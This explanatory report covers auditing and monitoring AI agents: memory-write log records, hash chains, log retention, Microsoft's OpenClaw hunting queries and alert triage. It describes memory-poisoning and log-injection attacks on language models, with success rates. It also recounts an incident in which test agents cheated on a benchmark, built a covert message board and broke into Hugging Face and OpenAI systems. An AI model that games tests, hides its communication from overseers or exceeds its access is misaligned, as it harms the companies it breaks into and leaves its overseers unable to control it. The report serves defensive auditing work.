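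### The extra fields that memory needs

AWS treats the write to memory as a good time for security checks, because stored content shapes what an agent does later. It is also a good time to make a log entry, because the agent may have no reason to reopen the original web page.

| Extra field | What it should show |
|---|---|
| Content before and after each write | Exactly what changed, including any wording that a merge removed |
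| Source | The page, email, user message or earlier memory that the content came from |
| Session and writer | When the write happened, and whether the agent, a scheduled job or another program made it |
| Every later retrieval | Which request prompted it, which version came back and what text reached the model |

If an agent has read five pages before it saves a note, a recorder outside the model can't determine which page the note came from, so the record should list all five as possible sources. The accounts assistant has read only one page when it saves the false account number. Here is the record of that write in Sharif's format, with the extra fields inside action_detail. The identifiers and hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

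```
{
  "record_id": "d01-004",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-02T10:14:22.310Z",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:accounts-assistant",
  "agent_version": "1.4.0",
  "session_id": "d01",
  "action_type": "tool_call",
  "action_detail": {
    "tool_name": "notes_write",
    "parameters_hash": "b81f",
    "memory_operation": "create",
    "memory_id": "note-17",
    "memory_version": 1,
    "hash_before": null,
    "hash_after": "3e9a",
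    "source_type": "web_page",
    "source_record_id": "d01-003",
    "derived_from": [],
    "written_by": "agent"
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "trust_level": "L2",
  "record_phase": "post_execution",
  "parent_record_id": "d01-003",
  "prev_hash": "77c0",
  "recording_component": "urn:gateway:accounts-log"
}
```

The text itself goes into a separate store with tighter access, under the same record_id. Sharif allows such a store for debugging.

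```
{
  "record_id": "d01-004",
  "before": null,
  "after": "Supplier bank account: 40718826"
}
```

Record d01-003 is the tool response that contained the web page. The content store should keep the page's address and text under that identifier, because the attacker may change or remove the page before anyone investigates.

On day 8, the record for the new supplier summary would list note-17 under derived_from, along with the older notes. On day 20, a retrieval record would show the request to pay the supplier, the version of the summary that the search returned, and the text that reached the model. An investigator could then follow the identifiers from the payment draft back to the web page.

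The retrieval record needs to include the delivered text as well as the memory's identifier. In the MemoryDojo run where Graphiti stored the hostile instructions but didn't return them, an identifier alone would have suggested that the agent had read them. The full text shows only what the model received, and the model may have ignored it.

Some memory writes don't go through the agent. A log that covered only the agent's tool calls would have missed Cisco's MemoryTrap attack, in which an installation script wrote the memory files. One remedy is to hash the memory files at the start of each session and compare the results with the last hash_after values in the log. A mismatch means a file changed without a log entry.

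AWS puts cryptographic signatures on memories at the fourth level, "proactive", of its scale for how well a company protects agent memory. Signatures can reveal tampering like MemoryTrap's, as long as the script can't get the signing key. They wouldn't have helped on day 1, because the assistant saved the false number through the normal route, so the note would have had a valid signature.

### Refused and failed actions

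Failed and blocked attempts also belong in the log. The agencies advise companies to prioritize cases where a guardrail fired or a person rejected an action. A record of Lakera's earlier failed attempts on an OpenClaw agent might have warned the agent's owner. AWS warns against logging only errors, because reconstructing the full sequence of events requires a record of successful actions too.

Sharif's format distinguishes an action that a policy denied from one that failed or timed out, and it has nine standard codes for the reasons for a denial. These work well when separate software blocks the action, but a refusal by the model is easier to miss. A model that declines to save a planted memory, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did, may never call the tool that saves memories, so a recorder that logs only tool calls would record nothing. The only traces may be the request and the model's reply,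 so the log should include both.

### A hash chain on three records

An intruder who gets into the log can change the evidence. A hash chain helps to expose this by using each record's hash in the calculation of the next one:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || record_i)

H is the hash function, || joins two texts end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Sharif's chain works similarly. Each record contains the hash of the whole previous record, which includes the hash of the record before that.

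SHA-256 takes too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that treats each record as a number below 100. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the record's number and keeps the last two digits. With h_0 = 0, three records from day 1 might give these results.

| Record | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The web page arrives | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
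| 2. The assistant saves the note | 71 | 7 × 12 + 71 = 155 | 55 |
| 3. The session ends | 30 | 7 × 55 + 30 = 415 | 15 |

Suppose an intruder edits record 2 to hide the source of the note, which changes the record's number to 26. Anyone who checks the chain now gets 7 × 12 + 26 = 110, which gives a hash of 10. The hash stored in the log for that record is 55, so the mismatch reveals the edit.

But an intruder who can edit the record can probably edit the hashes too. They replace 55 with 10, recalculate the last hash as 7 × 10 + 30 = 100, keep the last two digits, 00, and the chain looks correct again. SHA-256 doesn't prevent this, because anyone can compute it. The company will notice only if it stored the original final hash, 15, somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. Digital signatures also make this harder, unless the intruder has the signing key.

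Cutting off the end of the log takes even less work. If the intruder deletes record 3, the remaining hashes, 12 and 55, are still correct. The stored copy of the last hash, 15, again exposes the change, because the shortened log no longer ends with it. In Sharif's format, a session without a closing record counts as orphaned, which should prompt somebody to investigate. However, a crash can also leave a session without a closing record. The company also needs to store the latest hash often. If it does so once a day, an intruder can cut off almost a day's events without contradicting the last stored copy.

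Storing the hash elsewhere doesn't help detect an event that never entered the log. If the recorder missed the note on day 1, the chain would go straight from record 1 to the end of the session, and the final hash would be 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, or 14. The company would store 14, and every later check would match. Finding the missing event takes a second source of information. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports and system logs against each other. Here, the company could compare the memory store with the log and find a note that has no record of being written.

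Sharif's chain restarts with each session, which is a weakness for agents with persistent memory. Days 1, 8 and 20 would have three separate chains, so an intruder could delete all of day 1 and leave the other two valid. Sharif recommends putting a summary hash of each session in a separate store that accepts new entries but no changes. If the company also numbered the sessions, it would see that day 1 was missing. It could also link the chains by copying the last hash of each session into the first record of the next.

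Sharif also suggests that someone other than the agent's operator, such as a compliance team, run the unchangeable copy of the log. Automatic checks would compare it with the searchable copy hourly or daily.

### Volume and privacy

Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 GB of storage a year before compression. That would cost little, but the estimate leaves out the content of prompts and tool results. A prompt of 29,828 tokens, as in Microsoft's example, is about 120 KB of text, assuming the usual rough figure of four characters per token. Ten thousand such prompts a day would take up about 1.2 GB daily, or more than 400 GB a year.

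Much of that text would be repeated, because an agent typically resends the same context to the model at each step. The agencies warn that long reasoning chains and large contexts produce bulky, repetitive logs that make useful information hard to find. They recommend storage-efficient logging but do not name a method. One option is to store each distinct piece of text once, under its hash, and have log records refer to it by that hash.

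Privacy rules can conflict with the need for evidence. AWS advises removing personal data before storing a log, because anyone who later opens the log could see it. This makes sense for most logs, but a filter that removed bank details would also remove the false account number from the day 1 record. The record would show that the assistant had saved an account number, but nobody could tell whether it was the one in the payment draft.

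Replacing the data with hashes protects it less than it may seem, because someone can guess a short value and check the guess against the hash. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values. Sharif gives about 0.01 milliseconds for computing one hash, so someone who knew the rest of the note's wording could try every number in about 17 minutes. Sharif's claim that nobody can recover the original content from its hash is therefore true of a long document but not of a note like this. Sharif does acknowledge elsewhere that hashed records may still contain personal data.

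The two stores in the day 1 example are a reasonable compromise. The audit log, with its hashes and identifiers, can go into storage that prevents changes, such as AWS's Object Lock in compliance mode. The content store has stricter access but allows deletion, so the company can remove someone's data if they request erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Passwords and tokens shouldn't be in either store.

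If an audit record itself must be deleted, Sharif's draft replaces it with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's identifier, time and place in the chain but not its content. Because the content is gone, the record's hash no longer matches the prev_hash in the next record. The tombstone therefore also stores the original record's hash, and the checking software accepts the mismatch.

An intruder with write access could exploit this by replacing the day 1 record with a tombstone and giving a privacy request as the reason. The chain would still pass the check. The agencies' rule that a person must approve deletions would help, provided someone compares the tombstones with the approved requests.

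### How long to keep the log

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act cover only high-risk AI systems. *Article 12* of the Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. A more detailed list of what to record, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results, applies only to remote biometric identification systems (point 1(a) of Annex III).

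Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Article 19*, they must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. *Record keeping*, a guide to the Act, gives the same six-month minimum for them.

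None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. That amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain all three articles. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics. For systems built into certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

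Sharif's August revision still gives the old date, presents the biometric list as a general requirement, and cites a duty to follow recognised standards that Article 12 doesn't contain. A company therefore shouldn't rely on the draft's compliance checklist. An assistant that only prepares supplier payments probably isn't a high-risk system anyway, so the company in the example can treat the six months as a benchmark rather than a legal requirement.

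To be useful in an investigation, the record of a poisoned write must outlast the whole incident:

retention ≥ dormancy + time to discovery + time to investigate

In the example, the false account number is dormant for 19 days. Suppose the company pays the attacker on day 20, the real supplier complains on day 50, and the investigation takes two weeks. The record of the day 1 memory write then has to last until about day 64. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years. If only the debugging log recorded the write, the record would be gone before the assistant drafted the payment. A 30-day operational log would still contain it on day 20, but not when the supplier complained. A 90-day log would be long enough.

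Keeping records for six months would also be enough here, but not in every case. Entries in an ordinary notes file don't expire, so if the company pays a supplier once a year, a false account number could stay there for almost twelve months before the assistant used it. Sharif recommends keeping records of high-risk systems for twelve months and others for six, but even the twelve-month period could end before anyone noticed the theft. The longest MemoryDojo runs lasted 60 sessions, or about two months at one session a day, so they don't show how often a poisoned memory is still effective after half a year.

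A fixed number of months is therefore a poor rule for memory writes. It would be safer to keep the record of a write, and a copy of its source, for as long as the memory or anything derived from it exists, and then for another six months or so. Because this rule covers derived memories, the company would still need the day 1 record even if someone deleted the assistant's original note on day 10. The records needn't take much space. Twenty writes a day, at Sharif's upper figure of 2 KB per record, come to about 15 MB a year, plus the saved text.

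## Reviewing logs for suspicious behaviour: Microsoft's queries for OpenClaw

In February 2026, Microsoft published searches for finding OpenClaw on company computers and spotting signs of suspicious behaviour. They run in Defender XDR, a Microsoft product that collects security records from a company's computers and cloud accounts. Security teams call them hunting queries because analysts use them to look for activity that hasn't set off an alarm.

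Each query covers the past 30 days. The records describe running programs, changed files, network connections and app permissions, but not the content of an agent's notes.

### The queries

| Query | What it finds | Innocent activity that also matches | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtimes | Programs with OpenClaw's current or former names in their file name or command line | An approved trial, or someone opening a document called "openclaw notes" | Whether the machine is in an approved trial, who can reach its control service, recent installs |
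| Skill installs | Skills installed from ClawHub, rarest first | A skill that only one team needs | The approved list, lookalike names, the skill's files, what ran afterwards |
| Extension changes | New or altered files in the extensions folder of VS Code, a code editor | Automatic updates | The publisher, the source, any programs the extension started |
| App consents | Apps with high privileges in the company's cloud accounts | Backup software that needs wide access | The business need, the publisher, sudden changes in permissions |
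| Listening ports | Agent programs that accept incoming connections | OpenClaw's own control service | Whether the agent needs the connection, and who can reach it |
| Shells and download tools | Command shells, curl or wget started by the agent | Ordinary work, since OpenClaw runs commands for its users | Whether the new program touched stored credentials, installed packages or contacted an unusual address |

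Microsoft also gives a version of the first query for programs running in the cloud. The inventory depends on names, so an attacker could hide the program by renaming it. The queries for ports and shells use the same names, so they would miss it too.

The skill query takes the word after "clawhub install" in each command and counts the machines where it appears. It would miss a skill that someone copied into the skills folder by hand. Red Canary, a security company, also recommends looking for skills that appear on only one machine. It suggests starting with users who have access to important systems, because an agent on a lead engineer's laptop can do more damage than one on a marketing intern's.

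The extension and consent queries aren't specific to agents. Microsoft includes the extension query because a burst of extension changes often comes before suspicious activity on developers' machines, but a team that updates its tools frequently will get many results. The consent query lists every high-privilege app with a record from the past 30 days, although Microsoft describes it as a way to find new or changed apps. To see what changed, the analyst needs an earlier list to compare it with.

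OpenClaw's control service usually listens on port 18789, according to Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026). SOC Prime, another security company, advises restricting it to the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. A different port or a non-loopback address is therefore worth investigating. If outsiders can reach the service, Microsoft advises isolating the machine and replacing the agent's credentials. The published query needs a small correction because it sorts its results by Timestamp, a column that an earlier step removes. Sorting by LastSeen works.

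The shell query is probably the most useful against the attacks on OpenClaw described earlier. For example, HiddenLayer's web page made the agent run a shell command to download a script, and the query would match that command. But the query finds only programs that the agent started directly. If the agent starts a Python script and the script starts curl, the query finds neither.

### What the queries miss

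If the accounts assistant ran on OpenClaw, it could save the false account number and draft the payment without a new skill, extension, app consent, port or shell. Only the inventory query would list the assistant, and it would do so whether or not anything was wrong.

Microsoft has since made more detailed records available. Its *Configure Defender Advanced Hunting queries for agent activity* describes how analysts can search an agent's tool calls and model calls. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) wrote that Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, records every memory update in audit logs, where analysts can combine it with other evidence. This fills part of the gap for Copilot, but not for OpenClaw.

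A query by Alonso (2026) looks for suspicious phrases that recur in separate conversations with Copilot, which could be a sign of poisoned memory. Defender can also block malicious instructions before a local agent acts on them, and Microsoft lists OpenClaw among the supported agents on Windows. These tools may catch a planted command, but a false account number isn't a command or a suspicious phrase, so finding it requires comparing it with the correct number.

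### Comparing memory with an approved baseline

Microsoft asks owners to review an agent's saved instructions regularly for unexpected standing rules, newly trusted sources and changes in behaviour between runs. It doesn't give a procedure, but a simple one is possible when the memory is plain text. After a person has read and approved the memory files, the owner can save a copy where the agent can't change it. At each review, a script shows how the current files differ from that copy.

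Files such as SOUL.md and AGENTS.md should rarely change, so a person can read every altered line. Daily notes change all the time. For these, the script could pull out only the details that an attacker would want to replace, such as account numbers, email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses. If V(M_t) is the set of such details in memory after session t, and B is the approved set, the reviewer needs to check

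V(M_t) \ B

which means everything in the first set that isn't in the second. With a weekly review, the accounts assistant's result on day 7 is a single item, the account number 40718826. The reviewer calls the supplier, using a phone number from an old contract and not from the assistant's notes, and learns that the number is false.

If the first review is on day 14, the supplier summary is a new file, so a line-by-line comparison would mark every line as changed. The set comparison would still return one item, but it would miss a number written out in words and can't be used to judge a new rule.

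A person needs to review an agent's saved instructions together, because instructions that seem reasonable alone can be harmful in combination. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, gives an example. One instruction tells the agent to gather all the data for a financial report in one place, and another tells it to export any such collection to an outside backup. Together, they cause the agent to send the company's financial data to an outside party.

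A newly trusted source can look just as harmless. Microsoft (2026) describes a button with a hidden instruction that made an assistant remember one cloud company as the best choice for business investments. Its researchers found many real attempts of this kind, which used links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. A reviewer comparing memory with the baseline would see a recommendation that nobody at the company using the assistant had asked it to save.

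The review should cover scheduled tasks, permanently approved commands and app consents as well as notes. But if someone approves the whole memory on day 7 without calling the supplier, the false number becomes part of B, and no later comparison will flag it. It is safer to approve new details one at a time and record who confirmed each one and how.

The reviewer also needs the logs to find out when a change happened. By default OpenClaw writes them to a temporary folder that the computer clears at each restart, so IMDA recommends moving them to a permanent one.

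### Comparing words with actions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend automatic checks for differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. If an agent's stated plan is to tidy the supplier notes but it opens the payments tool, the check should raise an alert. The agencies also recommend comparing an agent's current goals with an approved specification before it acts, in case the goals have drifted.

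The accounts assistant would pass both checks on day 20. Its stated plan is to pay the supplier, the draft has the supplier's name on it, and preparing such payments is its job.

The agencies also recommend checking the agent's reports against independent system logs. This is more likely to work if the second source hasn't passed through the agent's memory. If the accounts system has its own record of the supplier's bank account, comparing it with the draft would show the mismatch.

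Some evidence suggests that reading an agent's own account isn't enough. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined runs in which an agent claimed to have finished a task but hadn't. In one test, each detection method could flag 10% of runs for human review. The best language-model judge found 13% of the false claims, while a small statistical classifier found 72%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and according to the paper, much better results would probably require checking the run against the actual state of the system.

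### A hundred false alarms for two attacks

Suppose the agents at a larger company make 10,000 tool calls a day, of which two are malicious. The company has a detector with a sensitivity of 95%, so it flags 95% of malicious calls, and a false positive rate of 1%, so it also flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day:

- True alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- False alarms: 9,998 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Share of alarms that are true: 1.9 / (1.9 + 100) ≈ 1.9%

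One person would need about eight and a half hours to review these alarms at five minutes each. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.019%, or one in 5,300 harmless calls, for half of the alarms to be true.

Detectors can look more reliable in tests than in real use because test sets usually contain a larger share of attacks. *StepShield* (2026) reports a language-model detector with a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. In its test set, 8.1% of runs went wrong, so about 60% of the alarms were true. *StepShield* describes the 8.1% rate as realistic, but if only two in 10,000 cases were malicious, about 0.3% of the same detector's alarms would be true. This comparison is rough because *StepShield* doesn't count individual tool calls.

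Repeated false alarms also make users trust a monitor less and respond less readily to the next alert, according to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026). The paper proposes using runs that the monitor confidently passed as safe to help identify false alarms. It acknowledges that harmless runs that trigger an alarm may not resemble those that don't.

### Grouping alerts by session and by memory

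One way to reduce the work is to review all the alerts from a session together. Suppose the 10,000 calls come from 500 sessions of 20 calls each, and the two malicious calls are in different sessions. If false alarms occur at random, the chance that a harmless session contains at least one is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

The reviewer would then open about 93 sessions instead of 102 alerts, which saves little work. Grouping by session still helps, because the reviewer sees what led up to each call.

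In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be random, because a harmless habit can set off the same alarm again and again. If the log records which memories the agent retrieved before each call, the reviewer can group alerts by memory item. Here is an invented but plausible day:

| Memory item behind the alert | Alerts | Decisions for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A note about running a nightly backup | 60 | 1 |
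| A saved instruction for fetching exchange rates | 25 | 1 |
| No shared memory | 15 | 15 |
| The supplier summary | 2 | 1 |

The reviewer now makes 18 decisions instead of 102. The two malicious calls are also in the same group, although they came from different sessions. Two payment drafts that rely on the same recently changed summary are more suspicious when the reviewer sees them together.

Grouping alerts could let an attacker change the address in the backup note and go unnoticed among the 60 backup alerts. Approval of a group should therefore expire when the memory's hash changes. The reviewer should also look for any alert that differs from the rest of its group, such as one where the data went to a different server.

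### Actions under a valid identity

An intruder with an agent's valid tokens, as in Microsoft's five-step chain, may do nothing unusual for a detector to find. The six agencies warn that detection models trained on normal behaviour may miss an impersonator until someone confirms that something is wrong.

If an agent uses an employee's account, it can be unclear who acted. Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem, Now With Queries* (2026) offers six Defender queries to help determine whether a person acted, the AI acted, or a person told the AI to act. The queries follow the chain of programs that an AI assistant started and mark the periods when it was active. Giving each agent its own account, as Microsoft recommends, makes it much easier to tell who acted.

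However, a reviewer can know that the agent acted without knowing whether someone had misled it. On day 20, the accounts assistant uses its own account and its usual tool, and only the destination of the payment is wrong.

### Log readers that follow the attacker's text

Because logs are long and repetitive, companies increasingly use language models to read them. But attackers can write part of a log. For example, a web server may record the web address a visitor requested or the username they tried, and either can contain an instruction to the model.

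In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested whether text planted in malicious log entries could make GPT-4o-mini classify them as harmless, using 120 entries in each condition. Text that told the model outright to ignore its instructions never worked. When the text pretended to come from a security administrator, the model labelled 68% of the entries harmless. Warning the model that log fields were untrusted data cut this to 15%.

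Summaries were easier to corrupt. With text that imitated the end of the log followed by a verdict, 96% of summaries left out the attack, played it down or called it harmless. Restricting the model to fixed answer formats reduced this to 38%. Across all attacks and tasks, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with the strongest defence. These results come from synthetic logs and one small, older model.

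*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found higher attack success rates across three production models, averaging 83.4% without defences. Splitting an instruction across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would miss it, worked 76.4% of the time. A combination of defences cut successful attacks by about 90% but didn't stop them all.

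The danger is greater if the model can act on what it reads. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models by having them investigate cloud logs that contained planted commands. The test software intercepted any command before it could run. Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command word for word in 86% of trials, GPT-4o in 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Sonnet still issued a different dangerous command in 19% of trials, even though it often noticed the planted text.

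When Shah told the models only to investigate and report, the share of trials in which they tried to run the command fell below 2% for every model except Llama, where it was still 30%. Security filters helped much less. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text outside a log. All eight models are older than today's best, so the exact rates may no longer apply, but the wide differences between models are a good reason to test a log reader before relying on it.

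Eye Security found a flaw in OpenClaw that let an outsider who could reach its control service write almost 14,800 characters into its logs without logging in. If the owner later asked the agent to fix a problem, the agent might read that text. In Eye Security's test, the agent detected the planted instructions and warned the user. GitHub's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026) confirms that OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13.

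Attackers have tried something similar against tools that analyse malware. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware that contains 38 fake system messages about crashes, full disks and other failures, meant to make an AI analyst give up or refuse to continue. SentinelLABS doesn't report that the messages fooled any tool, so this is evidence only of intent.

An agent's log may be especially risky to read, because a complete one includes the web pages and emails that the agent read. If the agent followed an instruction planted in one of them, a model reviewing the log might follow it too. The reviewing model should therefore be able to read and report but not run commands, change memory or close an important alert. Pandey and Bhujang also recommend requiring it to cite the log fields behind any finding that an event is harmless, so that a person or an ordinary program can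 check them. A script can compare account numbers with an approved list without using a language model, and it won't follow instructions hidden in the log.

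## A large log review: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must write a working attack on software with a known flaw, and many of them looked for ways to cheat. No outsider had poisoned the agents. Investigators had to work out from logs what more than a thousand agents had done, and they published a good deal about their methods.

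Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results of an outside review in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

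Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From the first message to attribution

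| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to OpenAI's package server, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message there for other agents |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but they let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the package server and replaces it |
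| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
| 9 July, 02:28 | The first action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production server gives the agents internal data |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |
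| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came more than eight days after the agents first got data out of Hugging Face. By then the agents had moved on to attacking OpenAI's own systems, and the alert was about those attacks.

OpenAI had earlier chances to act, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June the on-call staff found the board again and advised that the test could continue. After the outage in July, responders dealt with the captured server, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the board or realise what it meant. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

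Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several alerts together pointed to a break-in. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates this only to "earlier this week". The company had cut off the agents that Monday, so someone must have known about the attack by then.

Neither company could identify the attack alone. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. The companies could link their investigations through these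 shared details only because both had kept them.

### A message board outside any memory store

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own container, a closed-off computing environment. But the agents all installed software from the same package server. They found that they could create folders on it and see each other's folder names, so they wrote messages in the names.

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, where they asked questions, shared results, handed out work and set up personal mailboxes. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 13 July, after one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, some agents began to sign messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys that day. Others that found the board later copied the practice from messages already there.

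The agents used the package server as memory, though nobody had designed it for that. One agent started the main board and, the next morning, passed its research notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found nine agents that had received assignments traceable to the newer agent. The log of any one of those nine would show the instruction, but the reasons for it would be in other agents' logs.

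Container resets left a similar gap. They sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state and wiped its recent activity from the transcript, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. Some agents kept backup notes there for this reason. If a company rolled back such an agent, it would restore the agent's private memory to an earlier state, but the agent could then read the discarded material again on the board.

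The same thing could happen to the accounts assistant without any plotting between agents. If it had copied the false account number into a supplier spreadsheet that other agents use, restoring its notes from a snapshot would leave the false number in the spreadsheet. An inventory of an agent's memory therefore has to include every place that the agent can write to and that it or another agent can later read, even unlikely ones such as folder names.

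### Two recurrences after the July rebuild

OpenAI brought its replacement package server online at 01:16 on 6 July with none of the old messages on it. By 16:01 on 8 July, less than 63 hours later, an agent had made the first entry in a new board.

OpenAI puts the start of this board at 16:01, while Wijk and colleagues put its first message at about 23:00. They also write that the agent had discovered seven hours earlier that it could create folders, so OpenAI probably counted the agent's first test folder as the start.

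The agents couldn't have read the old messages on the new server, so something else must explain the recurrence. OpenAI points out that it had trained the research model while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. Its later review found that agents had sometimes used improvised channels in training and that the training had rewarded this. If training helped cause the recurrence, part of what persisted was in the model itself, and replacing a server can't remove it. This explanation isn't certain, because the agent that started the main board also reached the idea step by step, and the METR and Redwood review didn't cover training.

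The second recurrence has a simpler cause. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server, and used them to make themselves administrators again. The earlier agents had already stopped, but the files they left were enough as long as the server still accepted the key, so no hidden program needed to keep running in the meantime.

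### The records each party had

| Party | Main records | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own security data, and over 17,000 logged actions by the attacker | Didn't reveal which model was behind the attack |
| OpenAI | Transcripts with the agents' reasoning, the contents of the package server, security alerts, files from the outside storage account | Nobody had been monitoring the reasoning in most research runs |
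| Wijk and colleagues | A copy of the message board, about 1,300 transcripts, conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Six days on site, no direct access to OpenAI's systems |

Hugging Face later published a longer timeline. As quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, it covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups, which the company reconstructed from the agents' logs on a code sandbox. These logs let Hugging Face describe events from 9 July, two days before the agents entered its production systems. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

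The companies' records don't always agree. In Dubach's summary of the longer timeline, the agents ran a command with full privileges on an outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. In OpenAI's table, they first ran code on a customer's sandbox at the cloud company Modal at 08:30 that day. The entries could refer to two different sandboxes, or one record could be missing the earlier event. OpenAI doesn't discuss the difference.

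OpenAI had the most complete evidence, including the agents' own explanations of what they were doing. However, its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work and covered research runs much less. Most of the attack's logs went unread while the attack was happening.

### How the reviewers read so much material

Hugging Face had language-model agents read the whole log of attacker actions. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days.

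Hugging Face first tried commercial models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident, which is sensible for anyone who plans to search logs this way. The disclosure doesn't give an error rate, describe how people checked the results, or mention protection against instructions planted in the log.

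OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of training and test runs. It also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings. Its report gives few details of the method and no error rates, so readers can't judge how much the review missed.

Wijk and colleagues report that the part of the package server that held the board contained about 20 million files and folders. The agents began their messages with "zz", which put them at the top of the list, and a search for that prefix returned 1.2 million entries. Most of these were pieces of files, because agents had to split each file into about 179 pieces on average to fit it into folder names. After reassembling the pieces, the reviewers had roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They also looked at the remaining 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher and found no sign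 of deliberate messages.

Choosing the right transcripts took longer. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search is more likely to find agents that took part in the attack than those that only used the board. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for the board's name and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the reviewers already had. With the larger set, the reviewers corrected at least one misreading. They had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a stage of a project, but it was an agent's name.

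To test whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 is large enough for this sort of check. If 5% of the messages had come from missing agents, the chance of drawing none of them would be

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

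The check covers only the main board. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages on the package server, and agents also exchanged some files through outside services.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the reviewers used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, spending about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The model sorted messages into categories, searched for particular kinds of behaviour and picked out passages for people to read. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check thoroughly.

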